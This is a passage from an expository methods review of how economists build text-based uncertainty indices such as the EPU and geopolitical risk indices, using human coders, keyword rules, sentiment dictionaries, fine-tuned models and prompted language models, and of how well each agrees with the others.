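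Keith and colleagues compared the two rounds by pairing every new label with every original label on the same article. The labels matched in 70 percent of pairs for articles on which the original coders had agreed, and in 50 percent where they had disagreed. Keith and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that some of the language is ambiguous. But the second figure would be about 50 percent however the new coders answered, because when one original coder answered yes and the other no, any new label matches exactly one of them.

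How often the new coders agreed with one another is more informative. If ambiguous language caused the original disagreements, the new coders should tend to disagree over the same articles. If carelessness was the cause, they should agree about as often on those articles as on the ones the original coders agreed on.

| New coders' labels | Originals had agreed (19 articles) | Originals had split (18 articles) |
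|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Articles with a unanimous label | 7 | 5 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Average confidence | 3.81 | 3.85 |

The two groups are almost the same, and alpha is slightly higher for the supposedly ambiguous articles. Taken alone, this fits carelessness better than ambiguity. But 37 articles is a small sample, and the first group is probably not as clear as it looks, because most of its articles had only two original coders. If half of all readers would accept an article, two coders will agree on it half the time by chance, so some ambiguous articles must have ended up among the "agreed" ones.

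The experiment suggests that training matters. If the new coders had read the two kinds of article in the proportions found in the audit data, their pairwise agreement would have been about 0.67, compared with 0.80 for the students. The most obvious explanation is that the students had the long guide, the practice articles and the weekly meetings.

The best evidence for ambiguity comes from the articles themselves. In one opinion piece, a business owner discusses whether officials in Washington should let AT&T buy its rival T-Mobile. Arguing for a decision implies that it is still open, but the writer never calls it uncertain. Two of the five new coders answered yes, and neither answer seems careless. Four of the five accepted a report on threatened US tariffs on Japanese luxury cars, where the uncertainty is much more explicit. Some disagreement therefore reflects ambiguous language, but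 nobody has shown how much.

A larger study could test whether disagreements come from careless coders or ambiguous articles by giving each article to twenty or more coders. Carelessness would produce a few dissenters on almost every article, while ambiguity would produce nearly even splits on some articles and near unanimity on the rest. With only two coders, a researcher can ask each to mark the passage that led to their answer. If one coder had overlooked the passage and now changes the label, the disagreement was a slip. If both had read it and still disagree, the article is probably ambiguous, and coding it as yes or no discards information.

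### Scoring whole reports on a scale

Yes-or-no labels work for newspapers because there are thousands of articles to count. With only eight Beige Books a year, a count of relevant documents would be almost useless, so economists have scored the outlook in each report on a numerical scale. One version of this method goes back to *Methodological issues in forecasting* (Goldfarb, Stekler and David, 2005), which studied the very optimistic forecasts that American business analysts made in late 1930, just before the economy's worst year of the century.

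Lundquist and Stekler (2011), in *The Forecasting Performance of Business Economists During the Great Recession*, applied the method to 231 statements in the Wall Street Journal from 2007 and 2008. Their scale runs in steps of a quarter:

| Score | What the statement amounts to |
|---|---|
| 1 | The economy is strong or will expand very strongly |
| 3/4 | It is growing normally |
| 1/2 | It is growing modestly |
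| 1/4 | It is growing more slowly than usual, or the risk of recession is below 30% |
| 0 | The signs are mixed |
| −1/4 | It is visibly slowing, or the risk of recession is 30% to 60% |
| −1/2 | It is barely growing, or the risk of recession is above 60% |
| −3/4 | It is contracting, or in a mild recession |
| −1 | It is in or near a recession worse than any in recent history |

They scored statements about the present and the future separately and averaged each group by month. Averaging treats all steps on the scale as equal, but the gap between "strong" and "normal" may not be as large as the gap between "barely growing" and "contracting". The scale also mixes growth with the probability of a recession.

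A more serious problem is that the scale has ends. Stekler and Symington (2016), in *Evaluating qualitative forecasts*, scored the minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, for its 40 meetings from 2006 to 2010. They gave values to selected words and phrases, from "robust" down to "sharp and widespread decline", and combined them into a score between −1 and 1. They then converted the scores into growth rates. Ericsson (2015), in *Eliciting GDP Forecasts from the FOMC's Minutes Around the Financial Crisis*, showed that the conversion is almost exactly

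$$\text{growth} = 1.5 + 2.5 \times \text{score}$$

in percent a year. The lowest possible score therefore means that GDP is shrinking by 1 percent. In March 2009 the Federal Reserve's own staff estimated a fall of 6.5 percent for the current quarter, but the index could go no lower than −1. At most other meetings, the index and the staff forecasts were very close, so Ericsson thinks the scale, rather than a more cheerful committee, explains most of the gap.

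*Forecasting the 1937-1938 Recession* (Mathy and Roatta, 2018) uses a version of the scale that goes down to −2, on which "rapid decline" scores −3/4 and "disastrous collapse in output" scores −3/2. Anyone building such a scale should read the worst documents in the corpus before fixing its lower end.

There is little evidence on how closely scorers agree. Mathy and Roatta both scored the texts and settled their differences by discussion or by averaging. Lundquist and Stekler report no agreement figure. Balke and Petersen's Beige Book scores correlated at about 0.75 on average, ranging from 0.65 for the report of one regional Federal Reserve Bank to 0.82 for the national summary of retailing. They used the average of their two scores, which is more reliable than either score alone. If the two scorers are equally good and make independent errors, their average should correlate with that of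 another such pair at 2 × 0.75 / (1 + 0.75) = 0.86, by a standard formula.

Correlation is also a lenient measure of agreement. If one scorer always gives half a point more than the other, their scores correlate perfectly, although they never agree. Krippendorff's alpha, computed with squared differences, would count this gap as disagreement. The gap matters most when the scorers divide the documents between them, because the index then jumps whenever the scorer changes.

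Researchers have also checked the scores against economic data, with mixed success. Mathy and Roatta found a correlation of 0.91 between industrial production and their scores for the Federal Reserve Bulletin's accounts of current conditions. This result is less impressive because the Bulletin mostly printed statistics, and industrial production was one of the six indicators they scored. Lundquist and Stekler compared the Wall Street Journal statements with Beige Books that they had scored on the same scale. The newspaper was gloomier, but they had found some of the 2007 articles by searching for "recession", which would tend to select gloomy ones.

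The choice between early and revised data can change how accurate a document appears. Lundquist and Stekler compared statements about current conditions with payroll figures as first published, which is a fair test of whether economists understood the information they had. Balke and Petersen used final GDP, which is better for testing whether the Beige Book described the economy correctly. For the first quarter of 2008, statisticians later lowered their estimate of annualised US growth by 3.7 percentage points. Minutes that look much too optimistic against the revised figure may have been reasonable given the first estimate.

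## Selecting documents by keyword

Coders can read a few thousand articles, but an index covering decades of newspapers has to classify millions. The simplest way is to search for words. The EPU index still works this way, and Baker and colleagues used most of their coders' effort to improve one part of the search.

### The three groups of words

Baker and colleagues count an article if it contains at least one word from each of these groups:

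| Group | Words |
|---|---|
| Economy | economic, economy |
| Uncertainty | uncertain, uncertainty |
| Policy | Congress, deficit, Federal Reserve, legislation, regulation, White House |

The search also accepts variants of its keywords. Keith and colleagues list seven for the policy group: "the Fed", "regulations", "regulatory", "deficits", "congressional", "legislative" and "legislature". Baker and colleagues also mention "uncertainties" as a variant, but Keith and colleagues leave it out of the original list, so it is worth rebuilding the index both with and without it.

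The words can appear anywhere in the article, and one occurrence of each is enough. Here is what happens to four invented articles, cut down to a sentence or two:

| Article | Groups matched | Does the rule count it? | Would a coder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Uncertainty over whether Congress will renew the tax credit has dried up our orders, the owner said, though the wider economy is doing well." | All three | Yes | Yes |
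| "The valley's economy depends on the apple harvest, which is uncertain after a late frost. Growers will send a crate to the White House, as they do every year." | All three | Yes | No |
| "It remains unclear whether the government will extend the hiring subsidy, so small firms are waiting." | None | No | Yes |
| "The economy is growing, and there is no uncertainty about what the Federal Reserve will do next week." | All three | Yes | Probably not |

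The search would still miss the third article if "unclear" were changed to "uncertain", because "government" is not one of the policy words and the passage has no economy word. Keith and colleagues print six model sentences, taken from articles that coders accepted and from the coding guide, and these also contain no economy or policy words from the list.

The keyword rule works as well as it does because newspaper articles are long. A story about sales taxes or visas will usually mention the economy and Congress somewhere, even if the key sentence mentions neither. But long articles are also more likely to match than short ones, so a newspaper that switches to fewer, longer pieces may raise the index.

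### How the coders' labels picked the policy words

When coders accepted an article, they also recorded the policy terms in the passages about policy uncertainty. Baker and colleagues found 15 terms that came up often between 1985 and 2012. Six are the policy words listed above, and the other nine are "budget", "government", "House of Representatives", "policy", "president", "Senate", "spending", "tax" and "war". They then tried all of the roughly 32,000 combinations of four or more terms.

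Baker and colleagues used a computer to classify the audited articles with each combination of terms, then compared the results with the coders' labels. For each combination, they added the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which is the share of relevant articles, as labeled by the coders, that the combination missed. They chose the combination with the lowest sum as the policy list.

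Suppose coders accept 420 of 1,000 articles, and one keyword list misses 130 of those 420 (31 percent) and wrongly selects 170 of the other 580 (29 percent). Its score, the sum of the two error rates, is 60. Adding "tax" might cut the misses to 90 (21 percent) but raise the wrong selections to 260 (45 percent). The score would then be 66, so "tax" stays out. A perfect list would score 0, and a rule that selects everything or nothing scores 100.

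The numbers for "tax" are invented, but the 60 is realistic. Keith and colleagues measured a precision of 61 percent and a recall of 69 percent for the EPU rule on the audit's articles from 2007 to 2012. Combined with their accuracy figure, these results imply a false positive rate of about 29 percent.

The search term "tax" picked up articles that were not about policy. Baker and colleagues give the example of a February 1991 New York Times report on Treasury prices, which discusses economic uncertainty and mentions taxable and tax-exempt securities but does not discuss policy. Tax is still the largest single subject in the index. About 40 percent of the articles that pass the test contain a tax-related term, and they qualify because they also mention Congress, the deficit or another word on the list.

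For the index that goes back to 1900, Baker and colleagues repeated the exercise and added "tariff" and "war". Tariffs were a central political issue and a major source of revenue in the first half of the twentieth century, and that century's wars involved far more American troops and casualties per head than recent ones. They also added "business", "industry", "commerce" and "commercial" to the economy group, this time relying on informal checks. The longer economy list gives very similar results for recent decades and seems to work better for the early ones.

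Two further checks suggest that the policy list is hard to improve by adjusting it. Dropping any one of the six terms barely changes the index, probably because most articles contain several of them. More complicated conditions, such as also accepting articles with both "government" and "tax", did not noticeably reduce the errors.

The economy and uncertainty words never went through this process. Keith and colleagues extended them with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The nearest neighbours of "uncertain" and "uncertainty" included "unclear" and "unsure", which look right, but also "turmoil", "confusion" and "worries", which can describe a situation with no uncertainty. Keith and colleagues also had to remove some obvious mistakes by hand, such as "prospects". The World Bank's *Economic Policy Uncertainty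 Index (EPU)*, an adaptation for the Pacific, adds words including "unknown", "unstable", "undetermined" and "risky".

Longer keyword lists will match more articles, but it is much harder to tell whether the added articles are relevant, because the audit left out articles without the original economy and uncertainty words.

### Comparing the keyword index with the coders

A keyword rule can misclassify many articles and still produce a good index, provided its errors don't change much over time. Baker and colleagues therefore compared a quarterly series based on human coders' decisions with one based on the keyword rule, from 1985 to 2012. For the first, they multiplied the share of audited articles that coders accepted by the share of all articles in their ten newspapers that contained an economy word and an uncertainty word, then scaled the series to average 100. For the second, they replaced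 the coders' share with the share of audited articles that the rule accepted. The two series have a correlation of 0.86. The same comparison by year, from 1900 to 2010, gives 0.93.

Both figures are flattering, because a computer count that is common to both series does much of the work. This invented example shows how much difference it can make:

| Quarter | Economy-and-uncertainty articles per 10,000 | Coders accept | Rule accepts | Human index (unscaled) | Keyword index (unscaled) |
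|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40% | 40% | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 40 | 50% | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 80 | 40% | 50% | 32 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 40 | 32 |

The correlation between the coders' share and the rule's share is zero. The two indices still have a correlation of 0.82, but only because the number of economy-and-uncertainty articles doubled halfway through.

In the real data, too, this common count varies more than the share it is multiplied by. Baker and colleagues report averages for eight periods between 1985 and 2013, using a wider set of newspapers. Articles with economy and uncertainty words were 2.3 times as frequent in the highest period as in the lowest, while the share of these that also contained a policy word ranged only from 36 to 51 percent. So a fairly poor list of policy words could still have produced a high correlation. A tougher test would compare the two shares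 before multiplying them by the common count.

Another reason for caution is that Baker and colleagues tested the list on the same articles they used to choose it. They reply that they chose the words without looking at movements over time, so the comparison is "something of an independent check". This is a reasonable but partial answer. The annual correlation may be higher partly because each year has about 107 audited articles, compared with 33 per quarter, so chance affects it less.

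Baker and colleagues subtracted the human index from the keyword index, and the difference had almost no correlation with GDP growth (−0.02) or with the human index itself (0.004). This result is less famous but probably more useful to a forecaster, because if the rule had picked up more false positives in recessions, the index would have seemed to track the economy for the wrong reason. The test covers only errors in the policy step, so neither series will reflect it if journalists switch from "uncertain" to "unclear" in bad times.

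The best evidence for the economy and uncertainty words comes from a different test, in which Baker and colleagues kept those words but replaced the policy words with "stock price", "equity price" and "stock market". The resulting index had a correlation of 0.73 with the VIX, a measure of how much investors expect American share prices to swing over the next 30 days, calculated from option prices. The EPU index's correlation with the VIX was 0.58. This was their first attempt at a word list, and they used no coders.

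### Category indices

Adding a fourth group of words turns the general index into one for a particular policy area. For health care, an article must meet the criteria for the general index and also contain a term such as "health care", "hospital" or "health insurance". For monetary policy, the extra terms include "the Fed", "central bank", "interest rate" and "inflation". Baker and colleagues built 11 of these indices, some of them subcategories of others.

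Each extra condition leaves fewer articles. The table below starts with 100,000 articles and applies average shares that Baker and colleagues report. The shares come from two sets of newspapers, so the counts are approximate. The last column shows the typical month-to-month error if articles arrive at random, calculated as one divided by the square root of the count.

| Articles containing | Number left | Typical random error |
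|---|---|---|
| Economy and uncertainty words | 500 | 4% |
| Policy words as well | 235 | 7% |
| Monetary policy terms as well | 66 | 12% |
| Health care terms as well | 41 | 16% |
| Trade policy terms as well | 9 | 33% |

With nine articles a month, the trade index could easily rise by a third without any change in trade policy, so Baker and colleagues use the large NewsBank archive for the categories instead of their ten newspapers. The version Baker, Bloom and Davis publish as *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index* now uses more than 2,000 American newspapers.

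The narrower series look more volatile. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the overall category index never moved by more than 7 percent in a month, while Baker and colleagues' monetary policy index rose by 22 percent in January and fell by 15 percent in February. Some of this movement could reflect real news about the Federal Reserve, but a forecaster who responded to every such change would often be responding to noise.

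Each published category index has its own average of 100, so a trade index of 300 and a health care index of 150 don't mean that newspapers wrote more about trade. From 1985 to 2014, trade articles were only 3.8 percent as common as EPU articles overall, compared with 17.3 percent for health care and 28.1 percent for monetary policy. The categories also don't add up to the total, because one article can belong to several. An article that mentions Medicaid, for instance, counts under both health care and entitlement programmes.

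Reading the word list also helps in interpreting a spike. The FRED Blog, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, attributes movements in the "sovereign debt and currency crises" index mostly to threats of US government shutdowns. The terms for that category include "euro crisis", "Asian financial crisis" and "currency devaluation", and none concerns shutdowns. The eurozone crisis is far more likely to explain the high values of 2010 to 2013. The trade list contains "import tariffs" but not "tariffs" on its own, so the index can miss an article that is entirely about tariffs.

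A topic that dominates the news creates the opposite problem, because articles about other subjects mention it and match the search. Caldara and colleagues' separate trade policy uncertainty index counts articles in which trade and uncertainty words appear close together, which should be stricter than the EPU rule. In April 2025, when the United States announced tariffs on most imports, about 10 percent of all articles matched. In *From text to trouble*, an analysis for the European Central Bank, Schröder (2025) argues that many of these articles were about something else. One Reuters article from that June was about oil prices and the American strike on Iran, and mentioned tariffs as background.

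To correct the trade index, Schröder predicts it from other series, including the remaining EPU categories, a geopolitical risk index, the VIX and the actual tariff rate, and keeps only the part that they don't explain. The 2025 spikes in the corrected index are 20 percent as high as in the original.

This method probably removes too much. The tariff announcements themselves shook the stock market and raised other kinds of uncertainty, so some of what it discards is real uncertainty about trade policy. Coders could measure the false positives directly by reading a few hundred of the matching articles from April 2025, but they would first need to decide what counts as a false positive. Schröder treats articles about the uncertain effects of tariffs as a borderline case, while Baker and colleagues' definition clearly includes them.

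### Counting positive and negative words

Keywords can also be used to measure tone. A sentiment dictionary marks words as positive or negative. A common score is the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by the total number of words in the text. A 200-word report with six positive and ten negative words scores (6 − 10) / 200 = −0.02.

For years, finance researchers identified negative words using a Harvard dictionary built for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, tested it on 50,115 annual reports by American companies, containing 2.5 billion words. They concluded that 73.8 percent of the occurrences counted as negative were of words that are not usually negative in finance. "Tax", "cost", "capital" and "liability" are ordinary accounting terms, and "vice" usually appears as part of the title "vice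 president".

Some of these errors only add noise, but others make the score depend on a company's industry. "Cancer" counts against drug companies and "crude" against oil companies. In one mining company's report for 1999, "mine" made up more than a quarter of the words counted as negative.

Loughran and McDonald examined every word that appeared in at least 5 percent of the reports and compiled their own lists of 2,337 negative and 353 positive words. Companies whose reports contained more of the new negative words tended to have lower share returns over the four days from filing, while the Harvard list showed no such pattern. The relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.021, compared with −0.004 for the Harvard list, and neither list produced a profitable trading strategy.

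They also found that much of the damage comes from a few very common words, and that weighting can repair it. Their weight for a word in a report is

$$w = \frac{1+\log(\text{count in the report})}{1+\log(\text{average count per word in the report})} \times \log\frac{\text{all reports}}{\text{reports containing the word}}$$

Under the first factor, a word used ten times as often gets less than ten times the weight. The second factor gives little weight to words that nearly every company uses. "Loss" appears in more than 90 percent of the reports, so its second factor is below 0.11, while a word found in one report in a thousand gets 6.9. With these weights, the Harvard list and the new list gave broadly similar results.

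Negation is another difficulty. Loughran and McDonald ignore a positive word if "no", "not", "none", "neither", "never" or "nobody" appears among the three words before it. This rule catches "did not benefit" but misses "failed to benefit". They don't apply it to negative words, because companies rarely write phrases like "not downgraded". This may be sensible for annual reports, but a newspaper or the Beige Book could well report "no further losses", which the dictionary would score as bad news. Anyone applying a dictionary to a new corpus should check a sample for such errors.

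The right keywords depend on the purpose of the list as much as on the corpus. "Regulation" is a policy word in the EPU rule, but Loughran and McDonald put it on their list of words that suggest legal disputes. Their uncertainty list includes "approximate" and "depend", which would be far too broad for measuring policy uncertainty.

### When a keyword rule is good enough

The main advantage of keywords is that anyone can see why an article was counted and repeat the search. Keyword counts also require very little access to the text, whereas a language model can classify only articles that the researcher can obtain. Baker and colleagues could not get full articles from the Boston Globe or USA Today, but they could include both newspapers in the index because the archives show how many articles match a search.

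Errors in individual articles cause less trouble than changes in those errors over time. With a precision of 61 percent and a recall of 69 percent, the rule selects about 13 percent more articles than the coders do. If that surplus were the same every month, scaling the index to an average of 100 would remove it. But the errors can change over time in several ways.

A fixed keyword list can become outdated as vocabulary changes. The Economic Policy Uncertainty index's list, chosen for 1985 to 2012, omits "tariff". That was reasonable then but looks less so after 2025, although most articles about the new tariffs probably mention the White House, which is on the list. The tone of words can also change. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* finds that Loughran and McDonald's negative words have become less negative over time in annual reports.

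Writers can also learn which words are on a list and avoid them. Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use* describes companies replacing words on Loughran and McDonald's negative list with unlisted synonyms. A Canadian insurer reportedly used IBM's Watson software to check its wording. Loughran and McDonald expected this and made their list long so that it would be harder to avoid. They still maintain it, and the University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* marks the year they removed a word. Newspapers have no such reason to avoid "uncertainty", so the EPU rule is less vulnerable to this problem.

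Translation makes it hard to compare countries. A literal translation of "uncertain" may be a rarer or more formal word in another language, and the policy terms have to fit each country's institutions. Baker and colleagues consulted economists who were fluent in each language. For Japan, they began with articles that Japanese newspapers had themselves translated into English, picked out the ones that met the English criteria, and looked up the words in the Japanese originals. This method is better than using a dictionary, but it doesn't make error rates equal across countries.

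Scanning errors in old newspapers, such as "uncertamty" for "uncertainty", cause a keyword search to miss words. The rule counts an article only if all three of its keywords are scanned correctly. If each keyword has a 90 percent chance of being scanned correctly, the rule finds only 73 percent of the articles it should. If better print raises that chance to 99 percent, the rule finds 97 percent, and the index rises by a third with no change in the news. Hartley reports that language models trained on the coders' labels work well on noisy text.

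Baker and colleagues' American index has drifted upwards since the 1960s, and better scans could have contributed to that. Their British index shows no such drift, which is weak evidence against this explanation. A researcher could check by retyping a few pages from each decade and comparing the keyword counts with those from the scans.

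## Classifying documents with trained models and large language models

A keyword rule can use only the words on its list. To choose which articles count, a researcher can instead use a model that learns from labelled examples or follows written instructions. The three main ways to do this differ mostly in how many human labels they require.

### Three ways to build a classifier

The simplest is to train a statistical model on articles that coders have labelled. The researcher turns each article into a list of word counts, sets some articles aside for testing, and runs an algorithm that finds a weight for every word. For a new article, the model adds up the weighted counts and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

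$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1c_1 + \dots + w_Kc_K)}}$$

Here $c_k$ is how often word $k$ appears, $w_k$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. Keith and colleagues trained such a model on 1,844 articles from the EPU audit, using a vocabulary of 15,968 words. With so many more weights than articles, the algorithm can easily fit chance patterns in the sample, so it penalises large weights. Even so, the model labelled 88 percent of its training articles correctly but only 76 percent of new ones. A laptop can fit a model like this in minutes, whereas the student coders took 18 months to produce the labels.

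Word counts ignore order, so "the policy caused the uncertainty" and "the uncertainty caused the policy" have identical counts. A fine-tuned language model can tell them apart. Fine-tuning starts with a model that a developer has already trained on a huge amount of general text. The model turns an article into a list of numbers that depends on the words and their context, and a small final layer, the classification head, converts them into a score with the same kind of formula. The researcher then adjusts both the model and the classification head to reduce errors on labelled articles.

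Adjusting only the head takes less computation but performs much worse. When Hartley tried it with one model, its F1 (an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low) fell from 76.7 to 62.5 percent. Fine-tuning requires the same labels as the simpler method, plus time on graphics processors. Hartley used at least 576 processor hours to compare all the versions, but other researchers can download the finished models.

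In prompting, the researcher gives a language model written instructions and one article at a time, and the model returns a label or a score as text. The researcher trains nothing and needs labelled examples only to check the results. Iacoviello and Tong (2026), in *The AI-GPR Index*, paid about a hundredth of a cent per article to run GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on the first 2,000 characters. At that price, labelling all 12,009 articles in the EPU audit would cost about $1.20.

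### How much better are the trained models?

The table compares classifiers on articles from the EPU audit. The rows with 687 test articles come from Keith and colleagues, and the others from Hartley, who fine-tuned two larger models, Longformer and Llama 3.1. (The precision of Hartley's keyword rule is a calculation from its recall and F1.)

| Classifier | Test articles | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
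|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 687 from 2007–2012 | 61% | 69% | 70% |
| Word-count model | 687 from 2007–2012 | 69% | 72% | 76% |
| Keywords | 10,393 from 1900–2012 | about 63% | 45% | roughly 60% |
| Longformer | 1,040 from 1900–2012 | 72% | 82% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 | 1,040 from 1900–2012 | 77% | 79% | 78% |
| Longformer | 818 from 2006–2012 | 71% | 85% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 | 818 from 2006–2012 | 75% | 79% | 82% |

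The keyword rule finds 69 percent of the relevant articles in one study and 45 percent in the other. Part of the gap comes from the samples. Roughly two thirds of the audited articles are from before 1985, while Baker and colleagues chose the six policy words for 1985 to 2012 and added "tariff" and "war" for earlier decades. The word lists also differ, since Keith and colleagues included variants of the policy words, whereas Hartley lists only the six basic ones.

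Forecasters working with recent news would gain less than the jump in recall from 45 to 82 percent in Hartley's study suggests. On articles from about 2006 to 2012, accuracy rises from 70 percent with keywords to 76 percent with word counts and about 80 percent with the language models. This improvement is still useful, and there may be little room for more, since two student coders reading the same article agreed only 80 percent of the time.

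Longformer also made mistakes more often where the coders were unsure. It misclassified 37 percent of the articles that coders had marked as uncertain and 18 percent of those they had marked as certain. The keyword rule misclassified about 40 percent of each group.

Longer extracts also improve classification. Longformer's F1 was 57 percent with only the headline, 68 percent with the first 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 77 percent with the first 2,048. BERT, an older model, can process at most 512 tokens, which puts it at a disadvantage with newspaper articles.

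### From better labels to a different index

Keith and colleagues applied their keyword rule and their trained word-count model to 1.8 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007. The two indices had a correlation of only 0.38. Keith and colleagues conclude that this raises concerns about the keyword index, because the trained model is more accurate and its index correlates more strongly with the VIX, a measure of expected swings in share prices (0.26, against 0.15 for the keyword index). But elsewhere the paper gives 0.37 for the keyword index, which would make its correlation with the VIX the stronger of the two.

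The trained index has a more obvious flaw, since it implies that 20 to 40 percent of articles in the New York Times are about economic policy uncertainty, depending on how the scores are added up. The true share must be far lower, because only 0.5 percent of articles in Baker and colleagues' ten newspapers contain both an economy word and an uncertainty word. The model was trained on a sample in which every article contained those words and coders accepted about two in five. The sample included no labelled articles on unrelated subjects such as football. The correlation of 0.38 may therefore be due to faults in the trained model as much as in the keywords.

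Hartley instead compared indices within the audit sample, where coders had read every article. For this test, the models learned only from articles published up to 2005. From 2006 to 2012, the keyword index had a correlation of 0.24 with the index built from coders' labels. For Longformer, the main model, the correlation was 0.70 when Hartley counted articles scoring above a threshold and 0.78 when Hartley added up the article scores. For Llama, it was 0.71 with either method.

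Baker and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.86 for the keyword index, using quarterly data. Data frequency may explain none of the difference from Hartley's result, because a chart note in Hartley's study suggests the data are monthly but an appendix table labels the same correlations as quarterly. The choice of years explains a little, because the keyword index's correlation was higher before 2006 (0.48) and was 0.33 over the whole period from 1985 to 2012.

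The rest probably comes mostly from the count of economy-and-uncertainty articles by which Baker and colleagues, unlike Hartley, multiplied both series. If that count moves independently of the coders' share and the keyword share and varies $v$ times as much as they do in percentage terms, a correlation of $r$ between the shares becomes approximately

$$\frac{v^2 + r}{v^2 + 1}$$

between the two products. With $r$ = 0.33 and $v$ = 2, this is 0.87. A $v$ of 2 is realistic, since the count varies by a factor of 2.3 between periods and the share with a policy word by only 1.4. The multiplier alone could therefore account for the difference.

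Neither figure describes a full-scale index well. Hartley's test period contains only about 29 articles per quarter, so three extra mistakes in one direction move the share by ten percentage points. In an index built from whole newspapers, random mistakes would largely cancel out. The keyword rule probably performs better than the 0.24 suggests, though not as well as the 0.86 suggests.

Hartley also ran Longformer on about 360 million digitised articles published between 1800 and 1964. It flagged 1 to 3 percent of them, depending on the threshold, while the EPU keywords matched only 0.003 percent. The keywords certainly miss a lot in badly scanned newspapers from before the Federal Reserve existed. But 1 to 3 percent looks high. In modern newspapers, coders would accept about 0.2 percent of all articles, counting only those with the required economy and uncertainty words. Longformer was trained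 on the same restricted sample as Keith and colleagues' model, so it may share some of that model's problem. Coders would have to read a random sample of the flagged articles to find out.

### Why the link with share prices disappeared

An earlier study of US data had found that share prices tend to fall in months when the EPU index rises. Hartley tested this again for 1900 to 1950 with the equation

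$$R_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R_{t-1} + \beta_2\,\Delta \text{EPU}_t + \beta_3\,\Delta \text{EPU}_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $R_t$ is the month's return on US shares and $\Delta$ marks the monthly change in the logarithm of the index. With the published keyword index, $\beta_2$ was −0.033, so a 10 percent rise in the index went with a return about 0.3 percentage points lower. With Longformer's index it was −0.004, practically zero, at all three thresholds.

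The keyword index seems to differ from Longformer's by more than random noise. Such noise pulls these estimates towards zero, so the better classifier should otherwise have made the link stronger. Hartley's explanation is that words like "uncertainty" tend to appear in reports with an alarmed tone, whereas Longformer, like the coders, also counts calm ones.

To test this, Hartley sorted the selected articles by tone with FinBERT, a language model trained to label financial text. More than 80 percent were neutral and roughly one in eight was negative. An index built from only the negative articles gave a $\beta_2$ of −0.029 at the loosest threshold and −0.026 at the middle one, close to the original result. Neutral articles had no link with same-month returns. Averaging the estimates for negative, neutral and positive articles, weighted by the number of articles in each group, gives about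 −0.002 at the loosest threshold, so the large share of neutral articles is enough to hide the effect.

Even among negative articles, the link weakens as the threshold rises. Raising it from 0.40 to 0.90 cuts the number of these articles from 851,000 to 58,000. In those that remain, words about foreign nations are 70 percent rarer and military words 59 percent rarer. The link seems to come from articles in which economic policy overlaps with war. Longformer scores these articles as borderline, but the historical keyword index includes them because "war" is one of its policy words.

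This result warrants caution. The estimates at the two looser thresholds are so imprecise that −0.033 is within the margin of error. The keyword index also comes from six large newspapers and Longformer's from about 1,600 titles, though Hartley reasonably replies that different newspapers would not explain why selecting negative articles restores the link. A more serious problem is that FinBERT is likely to label a report about falling share prices as negative, so some of the restored link may show only that newspapers write gloomily when the market falls.

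A classifier that agrees more closely with human coders may count a different mix of articles, so a relationship found with the old index may not hold for the new one. Anyone replacing the classifier in a working forecast model should re-estimate the model and read some of the articles that only one of the two classifiers selects.

### Scoring the intensity of geopolitical risk

The Geopolitical Risk (GPR) index, which Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello published in 2022, counts articles in which words such as "war" appear close to words such as "threat". It excludes articles containing words like "movie" or "anniversary". Iacoviello and Tong kept its definition of geopolitical risk but replaced the word matching with a language model. They built their AI-GPR index from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Chicago Tribune for 1960 to 2025:

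1. A broad keyword search reduced 8.5 million articles to 4.6 million that contained at least one relevant word, such as "missile", "embargo" or "crisis".
2. GPT-4o-mini received each headline and the first 2,000 characters of the text, with instructions to score the geopolitical risk from 0 to 1. Films, obituaries and anniversaries were to get 0 unless they mentioned current risks, and so were purely domestic politics.
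3. For each day, they added up the scores, divided by the number of all articles in the three newspapers, and scaled the result to average 100 over 1985 to 2019.

The whole job cost about $450 and took about 250 hours of computing. About 1.2 million articles received a score above zero.

Because an article can score 0.2 or 0.8, the index reflects how serious the reported risk is as well as how often newspapers mention it. Iacoviello and Tong compared it with a keyword index built from the same three newspapers and found a correlation of 0.69. The AI index is less volatile, with a highest daily value of 718 compared with 1,200 for the keyword index, and it never drops to zero. It is also higher during the 1960s and 1970s and the Bosnian War.

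Iacoviello and Tong rated 1,050 articles themselves to check the model's scores. The correlation between their ratings and the model's was 0.81 overall and ranged from 0.78 to 0.85 by decade. This stability matters more for an index than the average correlation does, because errors that stay the same over time distort it less. The human rating was zero for 13 percent of the articles the model scored above zero, compared with 21 percent for the original keyword index.

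The keyword search in the first step leaves out little relevant coverage. In a random sample of 2,000 articles that the search had rejected, the model gave only 0.9 percent a score above zero, and those scores averaged 0.26. Scaled up to all the rejected articles, they would make up about 1.5 percent of the total score.

The wording of the scale is more questionable. The instructions define 0.0 to 0.2 as no mention of geopolitical risk and 0.2 to 0.4 as minor tensions, so a score of exactly 0.2 fits both descriptions. When the model scored an article above zero and the human reader scored it zero, the model's score was exactly 0.2 in nearly three quarters of cases. These articles still count towards the index. Separating the two bands would be easy and might remove many of the errors.

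The link with share prices was stronger for the AI index than for the keyword version. A typical rise in the AI index (one standard deviation of its changes) went with a weekly return 0.13 percentage points lower, compared with 0.09 for the keyword version. Iacoviello and Tong attribute the stronger link to less noise. The contrast with Hartley's result makes sense, because their scale gives alarming articles more weight, while Hartley's classifier counts calm and alarming articles equally.

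### Pooling the labels of several models

A researcher without human coders could have several language models label articles and combine their labels. Trust had five freely available models label the EPU audit's 12,000 articles from the same instructions. The best single model, Mistral-24B, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 with the human labels, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

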